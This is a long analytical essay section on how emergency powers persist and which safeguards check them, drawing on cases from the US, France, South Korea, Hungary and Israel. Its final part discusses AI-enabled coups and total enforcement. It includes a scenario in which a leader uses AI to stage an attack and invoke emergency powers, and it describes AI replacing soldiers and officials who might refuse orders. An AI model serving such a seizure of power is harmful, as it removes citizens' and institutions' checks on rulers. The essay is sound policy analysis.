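Collection under Section 702 continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and that the FISA court had reportedly approved a new one-year order in March, so the government can keep collecting until about March 2027. Companies must still comply, and the law still protects them from being sued for it. When an earlier surveillance law with similar wording expired in 2008, the court ruled that the government could keep enforcing its demands.

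If Congress does nothing, the government will then have to persuade the court that it has probable cause to believe each target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service notes that six days before the law expired, two Senate committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap.

In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By early December Congress had not settled whether to attach it to the annual defense bill, or whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans' data. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two leading Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator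 Mark Warner, were among those pushing for renewal before the new Congress took office. Privacy advocates complained that they were ignoring the voters in the midterm elections a few weeks earlier.

The sunset clause worked as its drafters intended, forcing Congress to vote repeatedly until a vote failed. But that took 18 years, and the surveillance continued for months after the law expired. Support for renewal came mainly from agencies and from members of Congress who work closely with them, including members of the party out of power, and had little to do with public fear of terrorism.

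### France: from emergency to ordinary law

France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. It let police search homes without a judge's approval and let officials confine people to their homes. Parliament extended it six times. President Emmanuel Macron ended it on November 1, 2017, so a count based only on declarations would treat the emergency as over after two years.

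Two days before France's state of emergency ended, a new counterterrorism law moved milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could close places of worship for inciting terrorism, set up security zones with searches at the entrance, and order a suspect to stay within one town and report to the police. Police could still search homes, but now needed a judge's permission. The government presented most of these powers as an experiment that would end in 2020. Parliament extended the experiment, then made the powers permanent in July 2021.

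The same 2021 law made another experiment permanent. Since 2015, French intelligence services had been allowed to run software on data about people's communications, such as who contacted whom and when, to look for patterns that might indicate a terrorist. This is a simple form of AI surveillance.

France introduced algorithmic video monitoring in a similar way, but without a crisis. A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics let the police test, for the first time, software that scans camera footage for events such as a crowd surge, a fire or an abandoned bag. The law forbade facial recognition. The trial was to last until March 2025, more than six months after the Games closed. An official evaluation found that the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at several other tasks, including detecting abandoned bags.

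Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, in a bill about security on public transport. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the bill. The government then put a new extension, to the end of 2027, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. A ratchet evidently does not require an emergency. This one began with a sporting event that had a fixed date, and it lasted because the software, contracts and trained operators were still in place afterwards.

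### What ended after COVID-19

Governments ended most COVID-19 restrictions, although these had been far harsher than anything in the French law. England lifted most of its legal limits on social contact in July 2021, and Denmark dropped nearly all of its rules in February 2022. Austria made vaccination compulsory for adults, suspended the law before anyone had to pay a fine, and repealed it in the summer of 2022. The United States ended its national emergency in April 2023.

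Governments also stopped running their tracing apps. Australia shut its app down in August 2022, after spending about A$21 million on it. England and Wales closed theirs in April 2023, and Germany put its app into hibernation that June.

Lockdowns were expensive, and everyone noticed them every day. Restaurant owners, parents and finance ministries had strong reasons to want them gone, and hardly any agency had a reason to keep them. The danger also had a visible end, since deaths fell once most people had vaccines or had survived an infection. Terrorism has no such visible end, because a year without attacks can mean either that the threat has passed or that the surveillance is working.

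The design of the apps also affected whether the police could obtain the data. In Germany and in England and Wales, records of who had met whom stayed on people's phones, so the government had no central list that the police might later want. Singapore's system could send its records to the authorities. Ministers had promised to use them only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain them for criminal investigations. After an outcry, parliament limited this to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism. The government wound the program down in February 2023 and deleted nearly all of the data.

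China's Covid health codes gave each person a color that determined whether they could board a train or enter a shop. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits, though none of them was a health risk. The government punished the officials. It abandoned most of the health code checks in December 2022, after street protests and while the economy was suffering.

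These comparisons cover too few measures to establish a rule, but they suggest that a power is more likely to last if it costs little to run, most people don't notice it, and some agency can find another use for it. Public opinion seems to matter most when a measure might end. Still, Dutch COVID-19 measures ended even though support for most of them held up for over a year, while American surveillance continued even though enthusiasm for it faded within months. People got rid of measures that inconvenienced them, so there may be little pressure to end the algorithms that French police run on camera footage, which inconvenience almost nobody.

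## Safeguards that held and safeguards that failed

A power that inconveniences nobody lasts until someone with authority, such as a legislator or judge, decides to end it. Link 7 is the claim that these people won't try, or will fail if they do. The most dramatic recent test of this claim took about six hours.

### Six hours in Seoul

Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol went on television and declared martial law, which puts the army in charge of public order. The country was not suffering an attack, an epidemic or a bank crash, but Yoon had spent months fighting an opposition that controlled the National Assembly. CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* notes that no president had declared martial law since 1980, and that Yoon cited the need to protect the country from "North Korean communist forces".

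Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* describes two safeguards in the country's constitution. The cabinet must review a declaration of martial law, and the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members, at least 151, request it.

The first safeguard, consultation with ministers, failed before the broadcast. Yoon called 11 ministers to his office and, according to several of them, simply told them what he had decided. The second safeguard, an Assembly vote to annul the decree, required 151 lawmakers to be present. At 10:40 p.m. the main opposition party called an emergency session, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, urged lawmakers to go to the Assembly. The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, joined the call to annul the decree, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. Martial law took effect at 11 p.m. An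 army order banned political activity, and Yoon sent troops to seize the Assembly and the election commission.

Police had blocked the gates, so some lawmakers, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. Woo reached the main chamber at around 12:35 a.m. as troops broke windows to get into the building, according to a timeline in the Dumas Clarion. Aides piled furniture in the hallways to slow the soldiers. Outside, thousands of people protested in the cold, and some surrounded the troops.

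At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. The soldiers began to withdraw soon afterwards, but Yoon did not agree to accept the vote until another televised address at 4:29 a.m., according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. His cabinet formally ended martial law a minute or so later.

The vote was unanimous, but if the troops had kept 40 of the 190 lawmakers outside, the Assembly would have been one vote short of the majority it needed. The troops had enough people and weapons to do this. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025,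 it credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their jobs passively.

The courts have since dealt with the case thoroughly but slowly. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the appeal verdict is due on January 26, 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence. His offenses in that case included violating the ministers' right to deliberate (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026), so he was punished for bypassing the cabinet safeguard, though 19 months late.

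The judges have not convicted everyone on every count. In November, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a retrial for former prime minister Han Duck-soo. It found that he took part in the insurrection only after the declaration of martial law, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026).

In another case that bears on link 1, a leader tried to create the threat himself. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. The court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 because it read one of the charges more narrowly, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). North Korea did not respond as he wanted, so Yoon declared an emergency that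 few people believed in. A real attack that week might have kept the crowd at home and made the soldiers more willing to obey.

Yoon's opponents have won both the presidential and the local elections since that night, but the share of South Koreans who call his actions an insurrection has fallen rapidly in polls, according to the Taiwanese site udn Global's *南韓戒嚴風暴2週年* (2026).

### Approval and termination by parliament

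Parliaments can check states of emergency by refusing to approve or extend them, or by voting to end them. Both methods work only if the leader does not control the parliament. The opposition held a majority in South Korea's parliament, but not in Hungary's in 2020.

On March 30, 2020, Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree for as long as the COVID-19 emergency lasted. The law had no end date, and it set prison terms of up to five years for spreading false or distorted information about the epidemic. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) opens with this law as an example of the danger to democracy.

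Parliament ended that authorization in June 2020, but this was only a limited safeguard because Parliament also passed a law that let the government declare a new kind of health emergency. The full emergency returned in November. In 2022, as the pandemic faded, Orbán's two-thirds majority amended the constitution so that a war in a neighboring country could also justify an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that the government often used these powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis. In February 2022, for example, it used the pandemic emergency to restrict a teachers' strike.

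Hungary's parliament approved every step, so counting approvals would make its safeguards look strong. Voters ended Orbán's rule in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election with a two-thirds majority. Hungary in late 2026 is an unusual test because its new government can rewrite the emergency rules without the opposition's help, as Orbán's did, and has the same temptation to keep the convenient ones.

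In Venezuela the opposition did win parliament, in the elections of December 2015. When President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency in January 2016, the National Assembly rejected it. The supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, upheld the decree anyway. South Korea's lawmakers would have faced the same problem if Yoon had been able to count on friendly judges.

The United States has a weaker rule than any of these countries had on paper. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that emergencies from as far back as 1933 were still in effect. The act requires the president to declare an emergency formally and name the laws that supply the powers. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end one by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

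In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive with votes the president had no chance to veto. Congress then amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency takes a resolution the president can veto. Ending one over the president's objection had required a simple majority in each house and now requires two-thirds of both, although nobody had set out to strengthen emergency powers.

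The difference decided the outcome in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of overriding him. Under South Korea's rule, those votes would have ended the emergency.

By 2025 more than 40 national emergencies were in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter responded to the hostage crisis in Iran. Most support sanctions on foreign governments or individuals and have little effect on Americans' daily lives, so the number overstates how much emergency rule there is. But it does show that yearly renewal is a weak check, since the president decides whether to renew his own emergency powers. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, with President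 Biden's signature, a month before he had planned to end it himself.

The table compares four sets of rules. Kenya's comes from the 2010 constitution described in the last section.

| Country | If nobody acts | Votes needed to end it against the leader's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | It ends after 14 days | None, since the leader's supporters need two-thirds to extend it |
| South Korea | It continues | More than half of all Assembly members |
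| Hungary, 2020 law | It continues | A majority in a parliament that Orbán's party controlled |
| United States | It ends after a year unless the president renews it | Two-thirds of both houses, if the president vetoes |

### Review by courts

Courts can act when parliament won't, without the majority party's permission. But somebody has to sue, judges know less than the government about the danger, and a ruling may come after the damage.

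The Israeli phone-tracking case is the best example of a court intervening while people were still frightened. In March 2020 the government authorized the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to use phone location data to find people who had been near COVID-19 patients. The cabinet issued the emergency regulation overnight, while a parliamentary subcommittee was still examining the plan. The country had just held its third inconclusive election in a year, and parliament had not yet formed its new oversight committees.

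The Supreme Court's first order, on March 19, let the tracking continue but would have stopped it within days if parliament had not set up a committee to supervise it. On April 26 the court ruled that the government would have to begin legislating within days if it wanted to keep using a secret service to track citizens who were not suspected of anything. Even then, the interim arrangement could last only a few weeks. The judges also gave infected journalists special protection, because a phone's location history could reveal their sources.

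The tracking stopped in June, when infections were low and the head of the Shin Bet did not want a permanent role in public health. Parliament authorized it by law in July, as a second wave began. The court ruled on it again on March 1, 2021, when Israel had already vaccinated much of its population. From the middle of that month, the government could track only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate with human investigators. The tracking soon ended. The government brought it back in November 2021 for suspected cases of the Omicron variant, and dropped it within a week.

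Israel's Supreme Court let the Shin Bet keep tracking phones to find COVID-19 contacts, but required the government to get parliament's consent. It narrowed the program a year later, once there was a less intrusive alternative. By then the Shin Bet had identified hundreds of thousands of people as contacts. A review by the state comptroller found that fewer than 5 percent of the people the Shin Bet flagged were infected, compared with about a quarter of those found by human investigators. The ruling came too late for people who had already stayed home for two weeks because a phone had been on the other side of a wall.

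The Shin Bet's epidemic tracking relied on an older system. According to Israeli press reports in March 2020, the agency had been collecting communications data on nearly everyone in the country since 2002 to fight terrorism. The judges ended the use of this data for epidemic tracking, but the counterterrorism collection continued.

American courts were similarly slow over tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then relied on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to tax imports from almost every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law did not authorize tariffs. By then, importers had paid well over $100 billion.

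Congress had tried to end some of the tariff emergencies before the Supreme Court ruled. The Senate voted in October 2025 to end several of them, but House leaders were using procedural rules to block similar votes. The block expired at the end of January 2026, and an attempt to extend it failed. On February 11, nine days before the Court's ruling, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

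The ruling was a clear defeat for the president, and he obeyed it. But the court decided only what the 1977 law allowed, not whether a trade deficit that had existed for about 50 years was an emergency. A president can still declare an emergency over almost anything. Within hours Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a 1974 law. Unlike the power he had claimed before, that law caps the rate at 15 percent and limits the tariff to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

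Turkey's Constitutional Court did far less, though more was at stake. The day after the coup attempt of July 2016, the authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors and arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. In October the remaining members ruled that they had no power to review emergency decrees, although the court had reviewed such decrees in 1991. The constitution had not changed on this point, but the judges interpreting it had just seen colleagues go to prison.

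### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends an emergency power unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. Lührmann and colleagues consider a fixed time limit best practice for emergency measures. They rated a country as riskier if it had no such limit and neither the legislature nor the regions could force the executive to give up its powers.

The Patriot Act is a good test of end dates because Congress treated its provisions differently. In 2001 it set 16 of the law's surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related power from 2004, until March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree and all three lapsed. Two of the original 16 provisions therefore expired, after 18 years. The surveillance law that expired in June 2026 also lasted 18 years.

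The sunset clause in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 mostly worked. Most of the temporary powers still in force expired on schedule in March 2022, two years after the act passed. Parliament also had to vote every six months on whether to keep these powers. In September 2020 the House of Commons kept them by 330 votes to 24, after a short debate in which members could only accept or reject the whole package. The act's safeguards did not cover England's lockdown rules, which the government made under a 1984 public health law with no sunset clause.

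Governments can get around a time limit on emergency powers by using another law or by declaring a new emergency. Egypt's 2014 constitution limits an emergency to three months, with one three-month extension if two-thirds of parliament agree. From 2017, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi let each emergency run out, waited a few days and declared the next one. This complied with the text but kept the country under emergency almost continuously for more than four years, until he ended the practice in October 2021. A rule against declaring a new emergency on the same grounds within, say, six months would have closed the gap if someone had been willing to enforce it.

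A sunset clause gives legislators who doubt an emergency power regular chances to end it, so it needs a parliament that contains such doubters. If each vote were a fresh decision, more frequent votes would make a power less likely to last. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing. Over 20 years, a power renewed every six years would survive its three votes about 73 percent of the time, while one renewed every year would survive its 20 votes only 12 percent of the time. But El Salvador's Assembly has renewed its state of exception more than 40 times in a row, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time with independent votes at those odds. The votes aren't independent because the same party casts the same votes every month.

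### Regional governments

A federal system divides power by territory, so a president who controls the capital may still need governors to carry out an order. In April 2020 Brazil's supreme court ruled that states and cities could impose their own distancing rules, even though President Jair Bolsonaro opposed lockdowns. Governors closed schools and shops, and he could not reopen them by decree. The ruling was a check on centralized control, although many Brazilians probably experienced it as more restriction.

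Illinois resisted through a more familiar safeguard, the courts. In October 2025 Trump took control of the state's National Guard, over the governor's objections, to protect immigration officers in the Chicago area. The state sued, and lower courts blocked the deployment. On December 23 the Supreme Court refused to allow it while the case continued, and Trump soon announced that he was pulling the Guard out of Chicago.

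In both of those cases a court backed the region. In India the central government instead used emergency rules to act in the region's place. It imposed direct rule on Jammu and Kashmir in 2018, which left the state without a working legislature. The constitution gave that legislature a say in any change to the state's status. In August 2019 the national parliament, acting in the legislature's place, approved the end of the state's autonomy and its division into two territories run from Delhi. India's supreme court upheld the end of autonomy in 2023. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Modi government has used formal emergency powers mainly in states that the opposition governs. In Turkey the government removed elected local officials during the emergency, especially in Kurdish areas.

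Regional governments seem to be a strong safeguard against a president who needs their cooperation, but a weak one against a national government that can dismiss them.

### Refusal and delay by officials and soldiers

Peru tested this safeguard twice. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and suspending the constitution. The army backed him, and tanks took up positions around Congress. Peru had suffered hyperinflation and a war with the Shining Path guerrillas, and polls put approval of his move at around 80 percent. He stayed in power until 2000.

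In December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and declaring an emergency government. The army and police issued a joint statement refusing to support him. Congress removed him within about two hours, and the police arrested him the same afternoon. Polls suggested that Peruvians disliked Congress even more than they disliked Castillo, so popular affection for Congress can't explain why he failed.

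The two cases fit the claim about public demand better than most evidence in this area. Fujimori acted in 1992 after a cascade of crises that the public wanted somebody to end, while Castillo was facing a corruption investigation. Officers deciding whether to obey probably considered who would be in charge the following week, and in 1992 that was clearly Fujimori.

People can refuse orders without being heroic. In Seoul, much of the refusal was slowness, such as troops walking when they could have run. In Israel, a security chief told ministers he would rather not have the job. But leaders can replace such people, as Turkey's government did when it purged the civil service, and a leader with two years to prepare will have fewer reluctant colonels than Yoon had. Using machines to do the colonels' work would remove the need to replace them.

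### How often a declining democracy recovers

Cases like these can be picked to support either side, so it helps to count them all. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, used V-Dem's ratings to look for every substantial and sustained decline in a democracy from 1900 to 2019, and found 96. Twelve were still going on when the data ended. Of the other 84, 19 (23 percent) stopped short of breakdown.

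Democracies can be resilient by avoiding a decline or by stopping one before democracy breaks down. They are good at avoiding declines, with 96 beginning in 4,374 country-years, or about 2.2 percent a year. Even so, at a constant rate, a democracy would have about a 36 percent chance of starting a decline within 20 years. The risk has also grown, since 59 of the 96 declines began after 1992. Democracies have a poor record of stopping declines before breakdown.

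Countries whose judges were independent, and whose leaders obeyed them, were less likely to begin declining and more likely to stop in time. Legislative oversight had no statistically significant association with either outcome. A long history of democracy helped with both, while wealth only helped keep decline from beginning.

The study's weak result for legislatures seems to conflict with what happened in South Korea, but the study mostly covers slow democratic declines, in which the leader has usually won control of parliament before moving against the courts. Yoon tried to seize control in one night, while the opposition held parliament.

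The strong result for courts needs more caution, partly because the measure of judicial constraints includes whether the executive respects court rulings and the constitution. A leader who ignores rulings is already doing part of what the study counts as decline, so ratings for courts and measured decline would move together even if judges had no influence. Boese and colleagues reduce this problem by using the previous year's rating for courts, and they make no firm causal claim. The number of cases is also small.

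Later work makes recovery look more common. In *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), Nord and colleagues at V-Dem counted "U-turns", which are declines soon followed by renewed improvement. About half of all declines since 1900 became U-turns, as did nearly three-quarters of those in the past 30 years. These figures don't contradict the 23 percent, because Nord and colleagues include declines in countries that were never democracies and count countries that broke down and then recovered. A democracy that has started to decline will therefore probably break down, but it often recovers afterward. Hungary's election fits that pattern. A month before voters removed the government, the Israel Democracy Institute's researchers no longer counted the country as a democracy.

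### Courts and parliaments during the pandemic

COVID-19 put nearly every government under the same pressure at once. The best-known theory before the pandemic, from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, held that legal safeguards would hardly matter. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argued that legislatures and courts always defer in a crisis because only the executive has the speed and information to deal with it, and that leaders are restrained by public opinion and elections but mostly not by law.

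Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested the theory against pandemic responses around the world in *The Bound Executive* (2021) and found it largely wrong. In many countries legislatures took part in the response, regional governments made their own decisions, and courts reviewed what the government did. Judges insisted on proper procedure, as in Israel, struck down some measures as disproportionate, and sometimes ordered a government to do more to protect people. Criticism also worked without a lawsuit in Norway, where the government substantially rewrote its first draft of an emergency law after lawyers and judges protested.

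In April 2020, Lührmann and colleagues at V-Dem rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic, 34 at medium risk and 47 at low risk. They looked at nine kinds of violation, such as limits on the media or emergency powers without a time limit, and raised a country's risk rating if its democracy had already been declining. These ratings were early forecasts of risk, and no wave of new dictatorships followed. V-Dem researchers later found that governments that broke democratic standards had no lower death rates than those that kept to them.

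Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that courts were bold when the danger was falling, since Israel's strictest ruling came after mass vaccination and the judges let the tracking run through the worst months. But the March 2020 order came when nobody knew how deadly the virus would be, and it forced the government to accept supervision within days.

### Whether the rules did the work

Strong democracies may simply tend to have good emergency rules, without those rules being what protects them. This view has much in its favor, since democracies and autocracies have, on average, equally permissive emergency constitutions, and Egypt's time limits were stricter than those of the United States.

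South Korea's own history provides an even better comparison. The constitution in force in 1980 also obliged the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly requested it. That May, lawmakers planned to meet and make that request. General Chun Doo-hwan, who had taken control of the army the previous December, extended martial law to the whole country, and soldiers kept the lawmakers out on the day of the session. Chun became president that summer. The rule was essentially the same in 2024, but the soldiers and the crowd were different, and the country had had 37 years of elections since 1987.

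The rule wasn't sufficient, but the 2024 votes suggest that it was necessary. Impeaching a president requires the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 members. The Assembly fell short on December 7 and succeeded on December 14, with 204. If ending martial law had also required 200 votes, the 190 lawmakers in the chamber would have been too few, and the soldiers in the corridor would have had no clear legal reason to leave. The simple threshold also made it clear when the matter was settled, so a sergeant could understand that the vote had passed without having a view on constitutional law.

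The American vote in 2019 supports the same conclusion. Congress was long established, independent and opposed to the emergency, but it lost because of a bad rule. Five years later, a younger democracy with a good rule got a better result.

Limits on emergency powers probably matter most in countries where a leader might abuse an emergency but doesn't fully control the institutions that could stop it. There, a clause can decide whether a vote in parliament is enough to end emergency rule, as it did in South Korea in 2024, when 190 legislators voted to lift martial law. A better clause changes little where a leader controls the parliament, the judges and the army, as in Venezuela, or where no leader would try to abuse an emergency.

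Leaders can also avoid the rules on emergency powers by not declaring an emergency. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), the full version of the Israel Democracy Institute's comparison, describes three routes by which emergencies damaged democracy in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. The first is formal emergency powers. The second is ordinary powers used to the same effect, such as the 49 decrees that Hugo Chávez issued under a temporary law in Venezuela, or India's steady use of presidential orders. The third is talk of urgency that makes a normal law seem too important to debate. Time limits, approval votes and most of the other safeguards in this section apply only to the first route. Judges who are still independent can also review ordinary laws and decrees, which may partly explain why courts do better than parliaments in the long-run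 data.

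## Whether the safeguards would work if AI did the enforcing

Courts, parliaments and reluctant officials have checked leaders under three conditions that no constitution guarantees. Crises ended, so legislators voted on renewing emergency powers after the country had calmed down. Enforcing the rules on everyone cost too much, and leaders depended on people who could refuse orders, such as the soldiers in Seoul. AI could weaken all three conditions without any change in the law.

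### Emergencies that end

In a 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on presidents' emergency powers has been that emergencies end. Courts usually deferred to presidents during wars, from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports to the internment of Japanese Americans, but the wars ended. AI could remove this limit by making it easier for foreign governments to find weaknesses in infrastructure and attack it at any hour, so that a president could always point to a live threat.

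His example begins with a foreign attack on the power grid, the financial system or water treatment. Within hours the president invokes emergency economic powers, a law for directing private industry, and the president's own constitutional authority. Software starts monitoring all network traffic, screening financial transactions and checking that companies running critical infrastructure comply with government orders. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it is still running when the next attack comes.

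Rozenshtein argues that nobody stops the president because the president acts before Congress can react, classification hides the details, and judges defer when a case involves national security and an emergency. The government's own AI may also be assessing which threats count as emergencies.

The point about secrecy is the strongest. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers and human rights groups who sued could not prove that the government had monitored them. A crowd can also surround soldiers enforcing martial law in the street, but not software that reads network traffic.

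The point about judges has weakened since he spoke. He cited President Trump's tariffs as a current use of emergency powers, and four months later the Supreme Court ruled them unlawful. But judges may be less willing to rule against emergency powers used in a blackout than against those used over a trade deficit.

A near-permanent emergency also requires people to keep treating attacks as exceptional. Burglaries happen every night, and governments don't declare emergencies over them. Cyberattacks could become routine in the same way, but the monitoring could continue even if people stopped worrying, because it would run until someone switched it off. The 48-hour example is therefore more convincing as a case of the ratchet effect than as a forecast of near-permanent emergency.

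### Enforcement too costly to be total

Governments have never been able to enforce every law. By Rozenshtein's count, the United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so prosecutors choose their cases and police overlook small offenses. This slack matters a great deal in an emergency, when orders tend to be broad. A night curfew applies to everyone, but the police fine only the people a patrol happens to meet.

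Legislators also set penalties with the expectation that some offenders won't be caught. Suppose police catch one curfew breaker in 500 and fine that person $500, so the average fine per violation is $1. If cameras and facial recognition caught everyone, the average would rise to $500, although nobody had voted for a harsher law.

The usual legal objections to unfair enforcement might not help when AI does the enforcing. Rozenshtein points out that software that treats identical violations identically could satisfy equal protection better than human officers do. A president could also claim that the duty to execute the laws faithfully requires total enforcement once it becomes possible. Rozenshtein imagines a single system that identifies every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and generates an order for each, which immigration officers then carry out.

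That example overstates what detection can do. The US government counted more than half a million visa overstays in fiscal year 2023. To deport someone, it also needs officers to find the person, somewhere to hold them, an immigration judge with time for the case and a seat on a plane. AI can speed up the paperwork, but it doesn't add detention space or flights.

Electronic penalties have no such bottleneck. Officials can stop a payment, freeze an account or turn a health code red, as they did in Zhengzhou, without sending anyone to a person's door. Australia's "Robodebt" program is a clear warning from a democracy. Its software compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and demanded repayment of any apparent excess. It averaged earnings over the whole year, so a person who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to owe money.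 The welfare agency went from about 20,000 such cases a year to about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed around A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people before court cases pushed it to abandon the method in late 2019. Although the program used simple arithmetic and no AI, it took more than three years to stop.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance can suppress dissent comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether unrest leads local authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. It used 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020. It also used 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies, drawn from almost 3 million government contracts.

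When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition the next quarter. Judging by the study's averages, about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with the usual 1.7 or so a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

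A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. To rule this out, the researchers looked at unrest that depended on the weather, since rain and thunder affect whether people gather. This gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Measuring whether the software worked was harder because the police bought most of it where unrest was already high. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that normally brings people out to protest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the software. One standard deviation more facial recognition software cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about half. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by institutions such as hospitals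 and schools, which suggests that the reduction came from identifying people and not from modern government in general.

None of this required public demand. Local security agencies made the purchases, and the people whose protests prompted them were asking for other things. Some residents may have approved, since the study did not measure public opinion, but their approval played no visible part. The finding may apply less to democracies, where courts and the press might challenge such contracts in ways that China's could not. The researchers also do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

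Police departments that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their new recruits worked at desks. An officer on patrol can choose to ignore a protester whom software would have identified.

### People who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this worry from patrol officers to whole armies and governments. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, which spreads power through a society. AI that outperformed human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace these people. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

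The three researchers do not think AI would serve one person by default. They expect people to press for systems that follow the law, but they see several ways for that effort to fail. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces and can plausibly argue that military machines should obey their commander. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order that looks legal. During the first hours of a disputed emergency, even lawyers may disagree about who is in charge.

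Crises would make these failures more likely, and cascading crises would give leaders more occasions to act in haste. Forethought warns that war could lead to rushed military deployments of AI, and that pandemics, disasters and political instability could prompt leaders to install AI systems under emergency powers with little oversight. In one Forethought scenario, a head of state uses AI to attack his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. President Yoon's drone flights had a similar purpose, but he needed people to carry them out.

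The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and no government has replaced its infantry with robots. Office work is much closer to automation. In early 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used a language model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email that pressed them to accept new conditions or resign, according to Rozenshtein. He expects a president could train a model on his own speeches and orders and use it to check every memo in the government. Civil servants could then no longer delay or quietly misread an instruction without somebody noticing. Refusal by officials will therefore probably weaken as a safeguard well before refusal by soldiers does.

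### Limits that still hold

AI enforcement would still involve people because AI systems make mistakes. When software looks for a few wanted people among millions, even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones, as in the earlier example of Bostrom's plotters. Someone has to decide which alerts to follow, and that person can use judgment.

Errors also give victims grounds to sue. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 because of a false facial recognition match. Under a 2024 settlement, the department may no longer arrest anyone based on such a match alone.

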